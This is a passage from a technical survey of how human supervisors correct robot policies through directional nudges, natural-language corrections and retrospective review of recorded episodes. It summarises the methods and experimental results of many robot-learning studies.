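| Picking up a can | 98.3% | 89.0% | 69.3% |
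| Lifting with two arms | 95.5% | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Average | 93.3% | 65.2% | 39.3% |

CLIC outperforms D-COACH by 54 points. When the two use similar policies, CLIC's average lead falls to 26 points, and D-COACH does better on the nut task. The rest of the gap comes from CLIC's flexible policy, although other methods that trained flexible policies to match each label exactly did poorly on nudges.

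Comparing nudges with full corrections is more directly relevant to replacing takeovers. When the teacher supplied the full corrective action instead of a nudge, the flexible version of CLIC succeeded 95.4% of the time, about two percentage points more than with nudges. Nudges also required about 40% more steps before performance levelled off. However, these nudges came from a scripted expert that checked the robot every second step and pointed exactly towards the best action. A person with arrow keys has only a few directions to choose from and can't respond nearly as often.

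The tests on a real robot arm used human teachers. One task was to catch a moving ball, a motion too fast for a person to demonstrate easily. After training with nudges, the arm always caught the ball within two attempts, and on the first attempt 40% of the time. In a pouring task, the teacher gave full corrections in the early episodes and switched to nudges for fine adjustments from episode 16. Success rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% at episode 41.

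### Learning to predict the nudges

CLIC and D-COACH build nudges into the policy. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, instead train a separate model, φ, to predict which nudge the person would give for any state and action. At run time, the model takes the person's place:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The model predicts a nudge, and the robot adds it to the action.
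3. The model examines the new action and predicts another nudge.
4. The process stops when the changes become very small or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

For example, if a walking robot is about to walk into a wall, the model might turn it 20 degrees to the left, then another 20, and then predict no further change. Errors can build up because each round moves the action further from the ones the person judged. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect more nudges on the revised actions, and can also limit the total change.

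The experiments used simulated billiards and a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Programs supplied the feedback in most of them. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 nudges cut the training steps for reinforcement learning by about a third, and good-or-bad ratings needed five times as many labels for the same speedup. In navigation, 350 to 500 nudges were enough, while ratings required almost ten times as many. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels in navigation, probably because heading straight for the goal usually works and is easy to copy.

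Information gain explains part of the advantage over ratings. In billiards, a shot earned a good rating if it was within 5 degrees of the correct one. A random shot is that close one time in 36, so each rating conveys at most about 0.18 bits. A choice between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already right" conveys about 1.16 bits, or six times as much, which is close to the measured ratio. In navigation, where the tolerance was 20 degrees, the same calculation gives a ratio of less than three, so it doesn't account for the tenfold difference.

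The researchers also gave 500 of these three-way answers themselves in under 40 minutes, an average of less than 4.8 seconds each. A policy trained with these answers guided a real four-legged robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

The model can also adapt a finished policy, but only for small changes. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, success fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 nudges raised it to 82%. In a new environment with doorways and narrow corridors, the original policy succeeded 68% of the time and collided in 4% of episodes. Unrestricted corrections from the model lowered success to 61% and raised collisions to 21%. A planner that could make equally large corrections reached 93% success, so the problem was the model's predictions. Designers should therefore limit how far such a model can override the policy, because outside familiar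 conditions its corrections can be more dangerous than none.

### From a push to a reward function

A nudge can also change what the robot is trying to achieve. Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance and return to their original path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat it as evidence about the person's objective, which the robot can't observe directly. A common way to represent the objective is to score each path ξ by a weighted sum of its features:

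R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

The features Φ might be the peg's clearance above the rim and the length of the path. The weights θ represent how much the person cares about each. When someone pushes the arm, the algorithm bends the planned path smoothly to fit the push, assumes that the person prefers the bent path, and adjusts the weights:

new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Suppose the weights are 0.2 for each centimetre of clearance and −1 for each centimetre of length. An upward push raises the clearance from 1 to 3 centimetres and lengthens the path from 10 to 11. With α = 0.1, the weight on clearance rises to 0.4 and the weight on length rises to −0.9. The robot then replans its path with these weights, so it will also keep more clearance at other holes. A corrective COACH update, by contrast, affects only actions in similar states.

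The second change is probably a mistake, since the person wanted more clearance and didn't mean to express a view about length. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, try to reduce such unintended learning. One way is to change only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, here clearance. A person could also pair the push with a phrase such as "stay higher".

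Several pushes may also form a single correction. To free the peg, a supervisor might first push the arm up and then straighten the peg. On its own, the first push seems to show that the supervisor wants the arm higher. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating pushes as independent events, and proposes learning from the whole sequence instead.

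Reward weights don't act as safety limits. If finishing quickly earns enough reward, the robot may still allow a scrape, no matter how clearly the supervisor objected to scraping.

### Cutting away unsafe constraints

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use nudges to learn a limit that the robot may not trade against its task. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again. Its plan ξ must minimise a known task cost J(ξ) while satisfying

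g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

The designer chooses the features φ, and the robot has to learn the r weights. In the peg task, the features could be tilt and downward speed, with φ₀ = −1. A plan would then be unsafe if the weighted sum of tilt and speed exceeded 1.

To keep plans away from the limit, the robot minimises

B(ξ) = J(ξ) − γ · ln(−g(ξ))

The second term grows without bound as a plan approaches the limit, and γ sets how cautious the robot is. Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, a nudge points in a direction that would lower B under the weights the supervisor has in mind. They also assume that the supervisor nudges before the robot becomes unsafe, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless. Only the direction of a nudge matters, so a gentle push counts as much as a hard one.

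With two weights, the possible values form a square, and each point in it is one candidate safety rule. The robot plans with one of these points as its current guess. Because the plan is the best one under that guess, no small nudge would improve it. Under other rules, a given nudge would be an improvement or a mistake. A straight line through the current guess separates these two groups of rules, and the algorithm discards the group under which the nudge would be a mistake. It also discards every rule under which the plan was already unsafe. With r weights, the square becomes an r-dimensional box and the line becomes a flat surface.

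Where the line falls depends on the robot's guess, so the guess should be near the middle of the remaining region. The algorithm fits the largest possible ellipse (or ellipsoid) inside the region and uses its centre. Xie and colleagues prove that each nudge then leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the acceptable weights include a ball of radius ρ, the algorithm finds an acceptable guess within

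K = ln( ball volume / starting volume ) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. To illustrate how this limit grows, the table uses a box with sides of length 2 and a ball of radius 0.1.

| Weights to learn, r | Most corrections needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 276 |
| 20 | 1,240 |

The bound is often higher than the number of corrections needed. For a simulated arm with five weights, the bound is 69 corrections, but the method needed only 25 to 30. In a simpler simulation, it needed about 12 on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction.

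Fifteen people then tried the method. In two simulated games, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in each game, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. They also made corrections by hand to a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving. They succeeded in 84% of these trials, with about seven corrections each.

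Most failures came from nudges in the wrong direction. Like a mistaken label in SABRE, a wrong nudge can make the algorithm permanently discard the true rule. The theory allows for some error if the algorithm averages several corrections before each cut, but this requires more human input. Late nudges are also a risk. The algorithm assumes that the robot's plan was still safe at the time of each nudge, which will sometimes be false because people's timing is inconsistent, as Zhang and colleagues found.

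If the designers choose a starting box that excludes the true weights, the guesses drift towards its edge and the algorithm reports a failure. The method has more difficulty with dangers that the robot never approaches. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the gate's top edge. The learned rule matched that edge but not the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a new target is below the gate. The guarantee therefore covers the number of corrections, but doesn't establish that the rule is right in places where nobody needed to give any.

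### Nudges on top of a running policy

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, compared nudges with takeovers on the same robot. They mounted a handle on the end of a robot arm and made the arm springy, so that a person could push it to change its course while the policy kept running. The person could feel how the policy was moving the arm and push only as hard as necessary. The person pressed a key on the handle to mark when a correction started and ended, and a sensor measured the contact forces.

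From these recordings, a small second network learns a residual, a correction that the robot adds to the original policy's action:

executed action = original policy's action + learned correction

The original policy doesn't change. It makes a new plan once a second, while the correcting network runs 50 times a second and also uses the measured forces. The network trains on both corrections and uncorrected stretches, where it should learn to make no correction. Training uses the moments just after a correction begins four times as often as other moments. Results got worse when the moments before a correction were given extra weight, since those moments mostly show the robot making mistakes.

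The two tasks were to slide a tool under books lying on a shelf and flip them upright, and to stretch a thin belt over two pulleys. The researchers trained a starting policy for each task on 150 demonstrations, then collected 50 correction episodes with each method. In the takeover condition, the person used the same handle, but the arm stopped following the policy and moved freely under their hand. Each result comes from 20 trials.

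| Correcting network trained on | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | 40% | 20% |
| Takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| Nudges | 100% | 70% |

Nudges beat takeovers by 45 percentage points on the book task (20 successes against 11) and by 30 points on the belt task (14 against 8). The gap on the book task is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the belt task, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine if the two methods were equally good.

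Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a takeover changes the force abruptly. When a person takes control while the arm is pressing on a book, the person can't match its force immediately, and the recording includes the resulting jolt. Networks trained on takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling the tool out before the book could stand. This resembles the adaptation phase that *ROVE* describes for humanoid robots. The advantage of nudges may be smaller in tasks with little contact.

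The benefit of nudges also depends on how the robot learns from them. Averaged across the ways of collecting corrections, fine-tuning the original policy on correction data lowered success by 30 points on the book task and 15 on the belt task. Retraining it from scratch on all the data made little difference. Even the correcting network was unstable when the researchers updated it after every ten episodes, and the resulting policy always failed at the book task. The researchers recommend starting with a policy that succeeds at least 10 to 20% of the time. The experiment therefore supports using nudges with a particular learning method to refine a partly competent policy.

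*Compliant Residual DAgger* trains the robot to imitate the nudges. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) argue that a nudge is often a poor action to copy, because a person chooses it to rescue one particular situation and it may cause trouble later. For instance, straightening one cup might knock over another. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction, uses nudges only to determine when and where to correct. A person supervises 8 to 10 runs per task and adds small corrections to the policy's actions with a handheld controller.

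To determine when to correct the robot, a classifier is trained to predict each nudge from the five moments before it. Moments during the nudge are misleading because the person has already moved the robot. A classifier trained on those moments never activated in ten unassisted runs, while the one trained on earlier moments activated in all ten.

The algorithm finds the combinations of joint movements that people used most in their corrections. The arm has seven joints, but two or three combinations accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The robot then practises alone, trying corrections only at the predicted moments and only along these combinations. Reinforcement learning selects the corrections that lead to success.

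Singh and colleagues tested the method on a real humanoid robot, with 12 trials per task.

| Task | Original policy | Imitating the nudges | Adaptive Residual Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total out of 36 | 12 | 11 | 27 |

Imitating the nudges was no better overall than leaving the policy alone. This doesn't contradict the success of imitation in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which used force measurements and about five times as many correction episodes. The imitating network also differed from the reward-trained one in more than its training method, because it could move all seven joints freely. When the researchers restricted it to the same joint combinations as the reward-trained network, it still predicted quite different corrections, but they didn't report how often it succeeded.

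The classifier is the weakest part for safety. In marker-task runs it hadn't trained on, it recognised only 17 of the 36 moments when a person began to correct the robot. That can be enough to improve performance, because any correction at the right moment helps, but a safety monitor that missed half the problems would be inadequate. The classifier also depends on the habits of the person who trained it.

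### Whether nudges save effort

Neither study measured human time or workload. Both reported the number of episodes with corrections, which is a poor measure of how long people spent pushing or how tired they became. Singh and colleagues also had no takeover condition, and they didn't count the human work needed for the robot's solo practice, such as resetting the trays and cups.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, nudging the arm may have been harder than taking over. The arm resisted nudges with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so holding it one centimetre off course would take about 10 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a one-litre bottle of water. During a takeover the stiffness was zero, so the person didn't have to push against this resistance. The training data for the belt task also included 15 episodes in which the person held the handle and marked the entire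 run as a correction, even when they were barely correcting anything. Their input in those episodes lasted the whole run instead of a brief part of it.

The handheld controller in Singh and colleagues' study takes less strength, but people use similar devices for takeovers. In both cases they have to watch the whole run, so a shorter input saves little attention. Among these methods, CueLearner has the best chance of reducing monitoring, because its labels are answers to questions about single actions, so nobody has to watch for the moment to intervene.

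Nudges also leave the policy in control, which is a disadvantage in an emergency. Xu and colleagues designed their handle so that people could influence the robot without completely overriding it, and Xie and colleagues gave participants a separate way to stop and reset the robot. A supervisor who gives only nudges would still need a stop button for errors that a small push can't correct.

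## Natural-language corrections

A supervisor can nudge the arm up, but can't use a nudge to explain that the peg must be straight before it goes into the hole. The supervisor can say that in about two seconds, without a controller, but it is difficult for the robot to turn the words into movements.

### Phrases in place of a controller

One common design splits the policy into two levels. A high-level policy looks at the camera images and picks a short phrase, such as "lift the peg". A low-level policy takes the phrase and the images and produces the movements. Because the levels communicate in words, a person can step in between them:

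executed action = low-level policy(images, phrase)

The system uses the supervisor's phrase if they have just given one, and otherwise uses the high-level policy's. It also saves the supervisor's phrase with the images from that moment as a training example for the high-level policy. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as HG-DAgger in which the actions are phrases instead of movements.

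The system's high-level policy picks a phrase every four seconds. The supervisor can interrupt by saying "stop" and then give a correction. The system also saves the two seconds before the interruption, to allow for reaction time. In the peg example, an interruption at second 17 would capture the peg touching the rim at second 15, but not the start of its tilt at second 13. Retraining changes only the high-level policy.

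Shi and colleagues tested the system on three long tasks with a two-armed robot. Operators without a background in computer science or robotics gave the corrections. The table shows how much success rates rose, in percentage points, across the stages of each task.

| Task | With live corrections | Retrained robot on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects into a plastic bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
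| Making a bag of trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning sticky sweets off a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections, although its training data contained them. After retraining, it produced phrases such as "open the gripper wider" on its own.

Even with a person choosing the phrases, the robot often failed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the low-level policy is the main limit, since a phrase is useful only if that policy can carry it out. Operators taught the policy to follow phrases by steering the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while narrating what they were doing. When a trained robot made a mistake they wanted to be able to correct by voice, they recorded demonstrations of that correction too. The bag task alone used about 1,200 different phrases. So the phrases replaced takeovers only after people had used remote control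 to teach the robot what the phrases meant. This extra work makes sense if the same phrases can be used for many later corrections.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) labelled the movements without human annotation. Its system is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. A program labelled every moment of 100,000 demonstrations based on the robot's recorded movements. If the arm was mainly moving forward while the gripper began to close, the label was "move arm forward and close gripper". The program produced more than 2,500 phrases.

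At each step, the model predicts a phrase, then an action that fits the phrase, the task and the scene. "Move arm left" can therefore mean carrying a packet to a point above a bowl in one task and fitting a lid onto a jar in another. To correct the robot, the supervisor types a phrase or presses a shortcut key.

### Phrases compared with teleoperation

Belkhale and colleagues also compared the phrases with takeovers. They used eight kitchen tasks:

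- flipping a bowl upright
- opening a pistachio jar
- closing the jar
- moving a bowl away from a cereal dispenser
- putting a bowl under the dispenser
- placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl
- taking a scoop from a basket
- pulling a napkin from a dispenser

RT-H learned from phrase corrections, while RT-2, a similar model without the phrase level, learned from virtual-reality teleoperation corrections through Intervention Weighted Regression. Each dataset contained 30 successful episodes per task, for a total of 240.

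| Corrections used for training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases, updating only the choice of phrase | 40% | 63% |
| Phrases, also updating the movements | 40% | 49% |
| Teleoperation | 25% | 13% |

Corrective phrases raised RT-H's success by 23 points, while teleoperated corrections lowered RT-2's by 12. This doesn't show that takeovers are generally harmful, since Ai and colleagues' arm improved greatly with 100 corrective episodes on a single task, collected over four rounds. RT-2 had 30 per task, from one round. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that RT-2 got worse partly because it had so little correction data and partly because the teleoperated movements differed too much from those in the original training data. When a supervisor corrects RT-H with a phrase, the robot's own policy still generates the movement, so retraining has less to change.

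The two models also started from different success rates and learned in different ways, so the experiment compares two complete systems. It matched the number of episodes rather than the amount of human time, so it does not show whether the phrases were quicker to give.

Retraining on phrases made the robot worse at one task. It usually grasped the oatmeal packet but then kept predicting "close gripper" instead of lifting it. The predicted phrases made the fault easy to find, and Belkhale and colleagues expect that a few "move arm up" corrections would fix it.

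### Turning movements into phrases

A takeover can also supply the verbal correction. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the supervisor corrects the arm with a 3D mouse, and a simple rule converts the movement into a phrase. This method is called "talk-and-tweak". The rule adds up the movement along each axis over five steps, or half a second, and includes a direction in the phrase if the total exceeds one millimetre. A correction of 4 millimetres to the right and 2 millimetres forward becomes "move right and forward".

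The main policy trains on the movements themselves. It generates each action from random noise, and a second network learns which noise produces the movement that a phrase describes. A person can then steer the robot with a phrase instead of the mouse. However, the rule that generates phrases ignores rotation, so a supervisor who straightened the peg without shifting it would produce no phrase, even though the arm needs that correction most.

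On three bolt-handling tasks, the system reached 100% success after 101 minutes of training on the robot. A version without the second network reached 86.7% after 128 minutes, and HG-DAgger averaged 25.3%. The test rules let an operator issue phrases when the robot made a mistake, so the perfect score may include human help. Talk-and-tweak makes each takeover more useful for training, but the supervisor still had to take over during training, and corrections made up about 15% of the data.

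### From "slower" to a reward

A phrase can also describe what the supervisor values. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses phrases such as "move slower" to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person will like a run.

Their system first learns what the phrases mean from pairs of runs, where each pair comes with a phrase that describes the difference. It represents each run as a list of numbers φ and each phrase as a direction ψ in the same space, so that "slower" points from fast runs towards slow ones. When a supervisor comments on a run, the system adds the comment's ψ to the run's φ to represent an improved run. It then trains the reward to make the improved run the more likely choice, using the same formula for noisy choices as Jeon and colleagues, with β = 1 and the original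 and improved runs as the options.

Suppose the current reward gives 0.5 points for each unit of speed, and "slower" reduces the speed by one unit. The improved run then scores half a point less than the original, and the formula gives a 38% chance that the supervisor prefers the improved run. Since the supervisor asked for this change, training lowers the weight on speed. At a weight of −0.5, the chance rises to 62%.

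A supervisor's choice to say "slower" rather than "stay higher" suggests that slowing down matters more to them. The system therefore also trains the reward to favour the requested change over changes that other phrases would have produced.

Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 comments on single runs and made 20 choices between pairs of runs. Comments took 11.3% less time on average, even though participants had to type them, because participants watched only one run per comment. Participants also scored the comment-based method 23.9% higher across the survey questions, although eight found the comparisons convenient and six found the comments convenient.

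The method requires preparation, in this case 321 recorded runs and 496 sentences covering speed, distance from the pan and success at the task. It can't yet interpret comments about objects not included in that preparation. As with rewards learned from nudges, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh what the supervisor asked for.

### When one sentence is enough

These systems all prepared the robot for the phrases it would receive. Two 2026 studies tested how well a sentence can correct a VLA that had no such preparation.

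In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two VLAs on 90 simulated household tasks and classified each instruction the models failed on by type of failure. The results were similar for both models.

| Type of failure | Share of failing instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% and 50% | The robot takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row |
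| Perception failure | 25% and 22% | Asked for the milk, the robot takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% and 22% | The robot reaches the right object but grasps a few centimetres too shallowly |
| Multi-step planning | 5% and 7% | The robot completes one step and abandons the next |

The correction method addresses only execution misalignment. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds that shift to the policy's actions during the window. The correction works like a nudge given in advance, and the system can repeat it on later attempts.

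In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks from the models' training and 33 of 328 on the new tasks. Kwon and colleagues didn't test how many runs would have succeeded on a second attempt without corrections, so some of these recoveries may be luck. The results on a real arm are more convincing. After the researchers moved the robot's base, it picked and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 attempts without corrections and in all 30 with them. A second familiar-object test gave the same result. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Successes at folding a shirt and stacking boxes remained at 0 out of 30.

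Each real-robot correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts, or 4 to 8 seconds per attempt. Reuse works only if the robot keeps making the same mistake. One correction applied to all 50 runs of a microwave task fixed five of the nine failures but turned eight of the 41 successes into failures.

The taxonomy shows which corrections this method can make, and they are a narrower set than language can express. A person can easily say "the other bowl," but no small shift in the arm's movement conveys that correction, so the policy itself would have to be able to follow spoken or written instructions.

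In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models do. They collected failed runs of simulated pick-and-place tasks and repeated each from the same starting state in three ways. A retry changed only the random seed, which controls the randomness in the model's actions. A correction kept the old seed and added one or two sentences of advice to the instruction. An inverted correction gave the opposite advice. The table shows the share of failed runs that succeeded when repeated.

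| Models | Failed runs | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general public models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two public models designed to follow instructions | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| All five, further trained on the original instructions | 1,046 | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| All five, further trained on richer instructions | 963 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

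For the public models, trying again worked better than advice. With richer instructions in training, corrections recovered nearly as many failures as retries did.

The comparison with retries is somewhat unfair to the corrections, because they were tested with the same random seed that had already led to failure. They were also machine-written, from a video of the failure and simulator data. Of the 50 the researchers checked, 44 matched what had gone wrong. A person might have given better advice. In Kwon and colleagues' study, corrections that a language model wrote from the same videos as the human recovered no failures, although the model was small and its prompts were simple.

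Park and colleagues also tested whether the models obeyed corrections, good or bad, so poor advice can't explain the results. They compared runs with opposite corrections, such as "left" and "right", and checked whether the gripper ended up further in the requested direction. The public models passed about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while models retrained on richer instructions passed about 84% of the time. If someone watched both runs and had to guess which one had received which correction, the public models' movements would give them about 0.003 bits of information by the entropy formula, and the retrained models' movements about 0.37 bits.

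Park and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. Robot datasets usually attach one instruction to a whole episode, so a model can learn to use words only to identify the task. The richer data described the movement in each segment of an episode. This didn't prepare the models for every kind of advice. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction specified which side was open. In all successful runs, the gripper passed over the barrier. The models also did no better than chance when told which end of the carrot to grasp. Such phrases were rare in the training data, which mostly described directions of movement.

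The barrier test is artificial, and all the experiments used one type of simulated arm. But the test resembles a situation where a spoken warning would be particularly valuable because the supervisor knows about a hazard that the cameras can't detect.

Rewording an instruction can also make a robot perform worse. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, observe that instructions with similar meanings can produce very different behaviour. They trained a language model to find phrases that helped a particular VLA, and a predictor of whether new phrases would work better than the original instruction. When the new phrases would have worsened performance, the system still used them 38.9% of the time in simulation and 61.1% on a real arm. Requiring a higher predicted benefit cut these rates to 9.3% and 2.2%. They chose that threshold using examples of harmful phrases,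 so its guarantee applies only to situations like those examples. A human supervisor has no such filter and would have to learn from experience which phrases the robot misinterprets.

### A reusable rule from a few takeovers

If a VLA can't follow a phrase directly, another system can translate it into a rule and use the rule to choose among the VLA's actions. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri et al., 2026) does this with a few takeovers and a short explanation of each, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The explanation identifies which part of the movement mattered, which the takeover alone doesn't show, but it doesn't specify how much tilt is too much.

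The system builds the rule in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, identifies the objects that the phrase refers to, and the system tracks them as sets of points in space.
2. The model writes a cost function with a gate, which specifies when the rule applies.
3. The system sets a trigger threshold from the moments before the takeover.
4. It checks that the cost was higher before the takeover than during the person's correction. If not, the model revises the rule.

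The cost has the form

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ · task cost)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction cost measures the problem, the task cost discourages actions that delay the task, and λ balances the two. For the peg, the gate might open when the tip is within two centimetres of the hole, and the correction cost might be the angle of tilt. When the gate is open and the tilt exceeds the threshold, the VLA proposes several possible movements. The system predicts where each would move the tracked points and carries out the one with the lowest cost, without changing the VLA.

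On a simulated task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, the method reached 84% success with eight corrections. HG-DAgger, which received its corrections in batches of ten, reached 28%. On three real tasks with three to six corrections each, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The methods differ in both the feedback and how the robot learns from it, so these comparisons don't isolate the contribution of the phrase.

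Bahety and colleagues also tested whether a rule transfers to new scenes. From a single correction, the system learned to avoid hitting the machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system detected the danger and avoided the collision every time. This is the most direct evidence that a phrase and one takeover can replace further takeovers for the same hazard. But ten trials is a small sample, and a system that prevented only about 74% of such collisions would still avoid all ten one time in 20.

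The threshold is a potential weakness. It equals the lowest cost recorded while the gate was open in a fixed period before the takeover. If that period began before the peg started to tilt, the threshold would fall to the cost of the slight tilt in a normal run, and the system would intervene almost every time. The method also can't help when every movement the VLA proposes is bad.

### What words convey well and badly

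Language can make clear what a correction is about. An upward push could be interpreted as a preference about path length as well as clearance, but "keep clear of the rim" is only about clearance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) makes the same case for language, and describes a system that uses spoken or written corrections to add a missing feature to the robot's description of the task, broaden one that is too specific, or hide an irrelevant one. A supervisor could use this system to make the arm consider tilt or ignore the peg's colour.

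Words can also express a rule that applies beyond the current episode. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a system that saves a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top" in a file of skills, which it can consult again when placing a box on a shelf. A nudge or a takeover shows the robot what to do in one situation, but the robot has to work out how far to generalise.

Choosing one of RT-H's 2,500 phrases conveys up to 11.3 bits, more than twice the 4.8 bits of a nudge's direction. But few of those bits specify quantities such as distance. Kwon and colleagues' system distinguishes three sizes of movement ("slightly", "more" and "much"), which convey at most 1.6 bits about how far to move. Finer phrases such as "move arm forward slowly" would guide the robot better, but Belkhale and colleagues point out that they are also harder for the high-level model to predict.

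Exact position is therefore difficult to convey. If a supervisor says "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, they have to say "move arm right" and hope it stops in time. Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge that this can be slower than teleoperation, especially on unfamiliar tasks. Force is even harder to convey, because people have no everyday units for how hard to press on a peg. Bahety and colleagues' rules describe only where things are in space, not contact forces, so a rule could keep the peg straight while the arm pushed hard enough to break it. Warnings can also be too vague. "Be careful around that stove" doesn't specify whether the robot should slow down, keep its distance or do both, and Hirota and colleagues leave interpreting such comments to future work.

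Speech is also slow compared with the robot. Saying "Straighten the peg before you push" takes about two seconds, in which time the arm takes 20 actions. Shi and colleagues' operators therefore said "stop" first and explained the correction once the robot was still. A person who writes the correction afterwards can specify the timing to a fraction of a second, as in Kwon and colleagues' study, but only after the failure has happened once.

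## Retrospective review of logged episodes

A live supervisor has to keep up with the robot and react in time. Someone reviewing a recording can pause when a peg jams at second 15, rewind to second 13 and mark when it started to tilt. Retrospective review requires no controller or quick reactions, and it can be done days later and far from the robot.

### How review saves attention

Review can shorten monitoring time because the reviewer can skip the uneventful approach to the hole, speed up slow stretches, or look at moments from many episodes side by side. A program can also filter the recordings, for instance by selecting the runs in which the peg never went in.

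In the invented 30-second episode from earlier, a live stop that is accurate to a second conveys at most 0.17 bits per second of attention. Suppose a reviewer who already knows that the episode failed starts near the end and takes ten seconds of viewing to find the second in which the failure began. Choosing one second out of 30 conveys up to 4.9 bits, or 0.49 bits per second of attention, almost three times the maximum for the live stop.

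But these shortcuts can hide safety problems. Fast playback makes a brief scrape easy to miss, and a filter that keeps only failed runs discards every run that succeeded despite a mishap. In *FailPatch*, a method for repairing VLAs after failures, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 check 200 successful simulated runs for visible trouble such as collisions and failed placements. It flagged 22 of them, and 18 of 150 on a real robot.

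Several people can also judge the same recording. If three reviewers each give the wrong yes/no answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. When both answers are equally likely, the majority label provides about 0.82 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for one reviewer's label. Labelling three different episodes once each would provide more information for the same work, so repeated review makes the most sense where a wrong label would have serious consequences. Extra reviewers don't help if the camera angle hides the danger from all of them.

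### Five million marks

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) used retrospective review on a large scale at DeepMind. Their agent followed a person's instructions to move around a simulated house, handle objects and answer questions. It had first learned by imitating people.

Raters browsed recordings of five-minute episodes and clicked on moments when the agent made clear progress towards its instructed goal or moved away from it. When the instruction was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, for example, they marked picking up the roll as good and dropping it on the floor as bad. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes (roughly 30,000 hours of recordings), or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater. In some episodes, a second person had taken over when the agent was failing,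 so the raters also saw mistakes followed by human corrections.

Comparing whole episodes would have been difficult, because the instructions and the surroundings varied so much. Abramson and colleagues instead interpreted each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. A good mark means that the rater prefers the situation after it to the situation before it, and a bad mark means the reverse. A neural network learns a score U for the episode up to any moment, using the formula

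P(the later moment is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(later) − U(earlier))))

If U is one point higher after a mark than before it, the probability that the mark was good is 73%. Training skips pairs of moments with both good and bad marks between them. The agent's reward at each step is then the change in U:

reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

These rewards add up to the total change in U over the episode. An arm that tilts the peg and straightens it again therefore gains no net reward, as long as the network gives the same score to the same situation. This reduces the risk of positive reward cycles.

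The agent practised in recreated sessions that replayed the person's original instructions, so the person couldn't respond to anything new that it did. Afterwards, people gave it live instructions and judged 89% of its attempts successful, which was 93% of the human success rate and significantly better than an agent trained by imitation alone. On an automatically scored task of placing one object beside another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation-trained agent. For a tower-building task, the researchers repeated the cycle of recording, marking and training, and after the second round the agent outperformed people.

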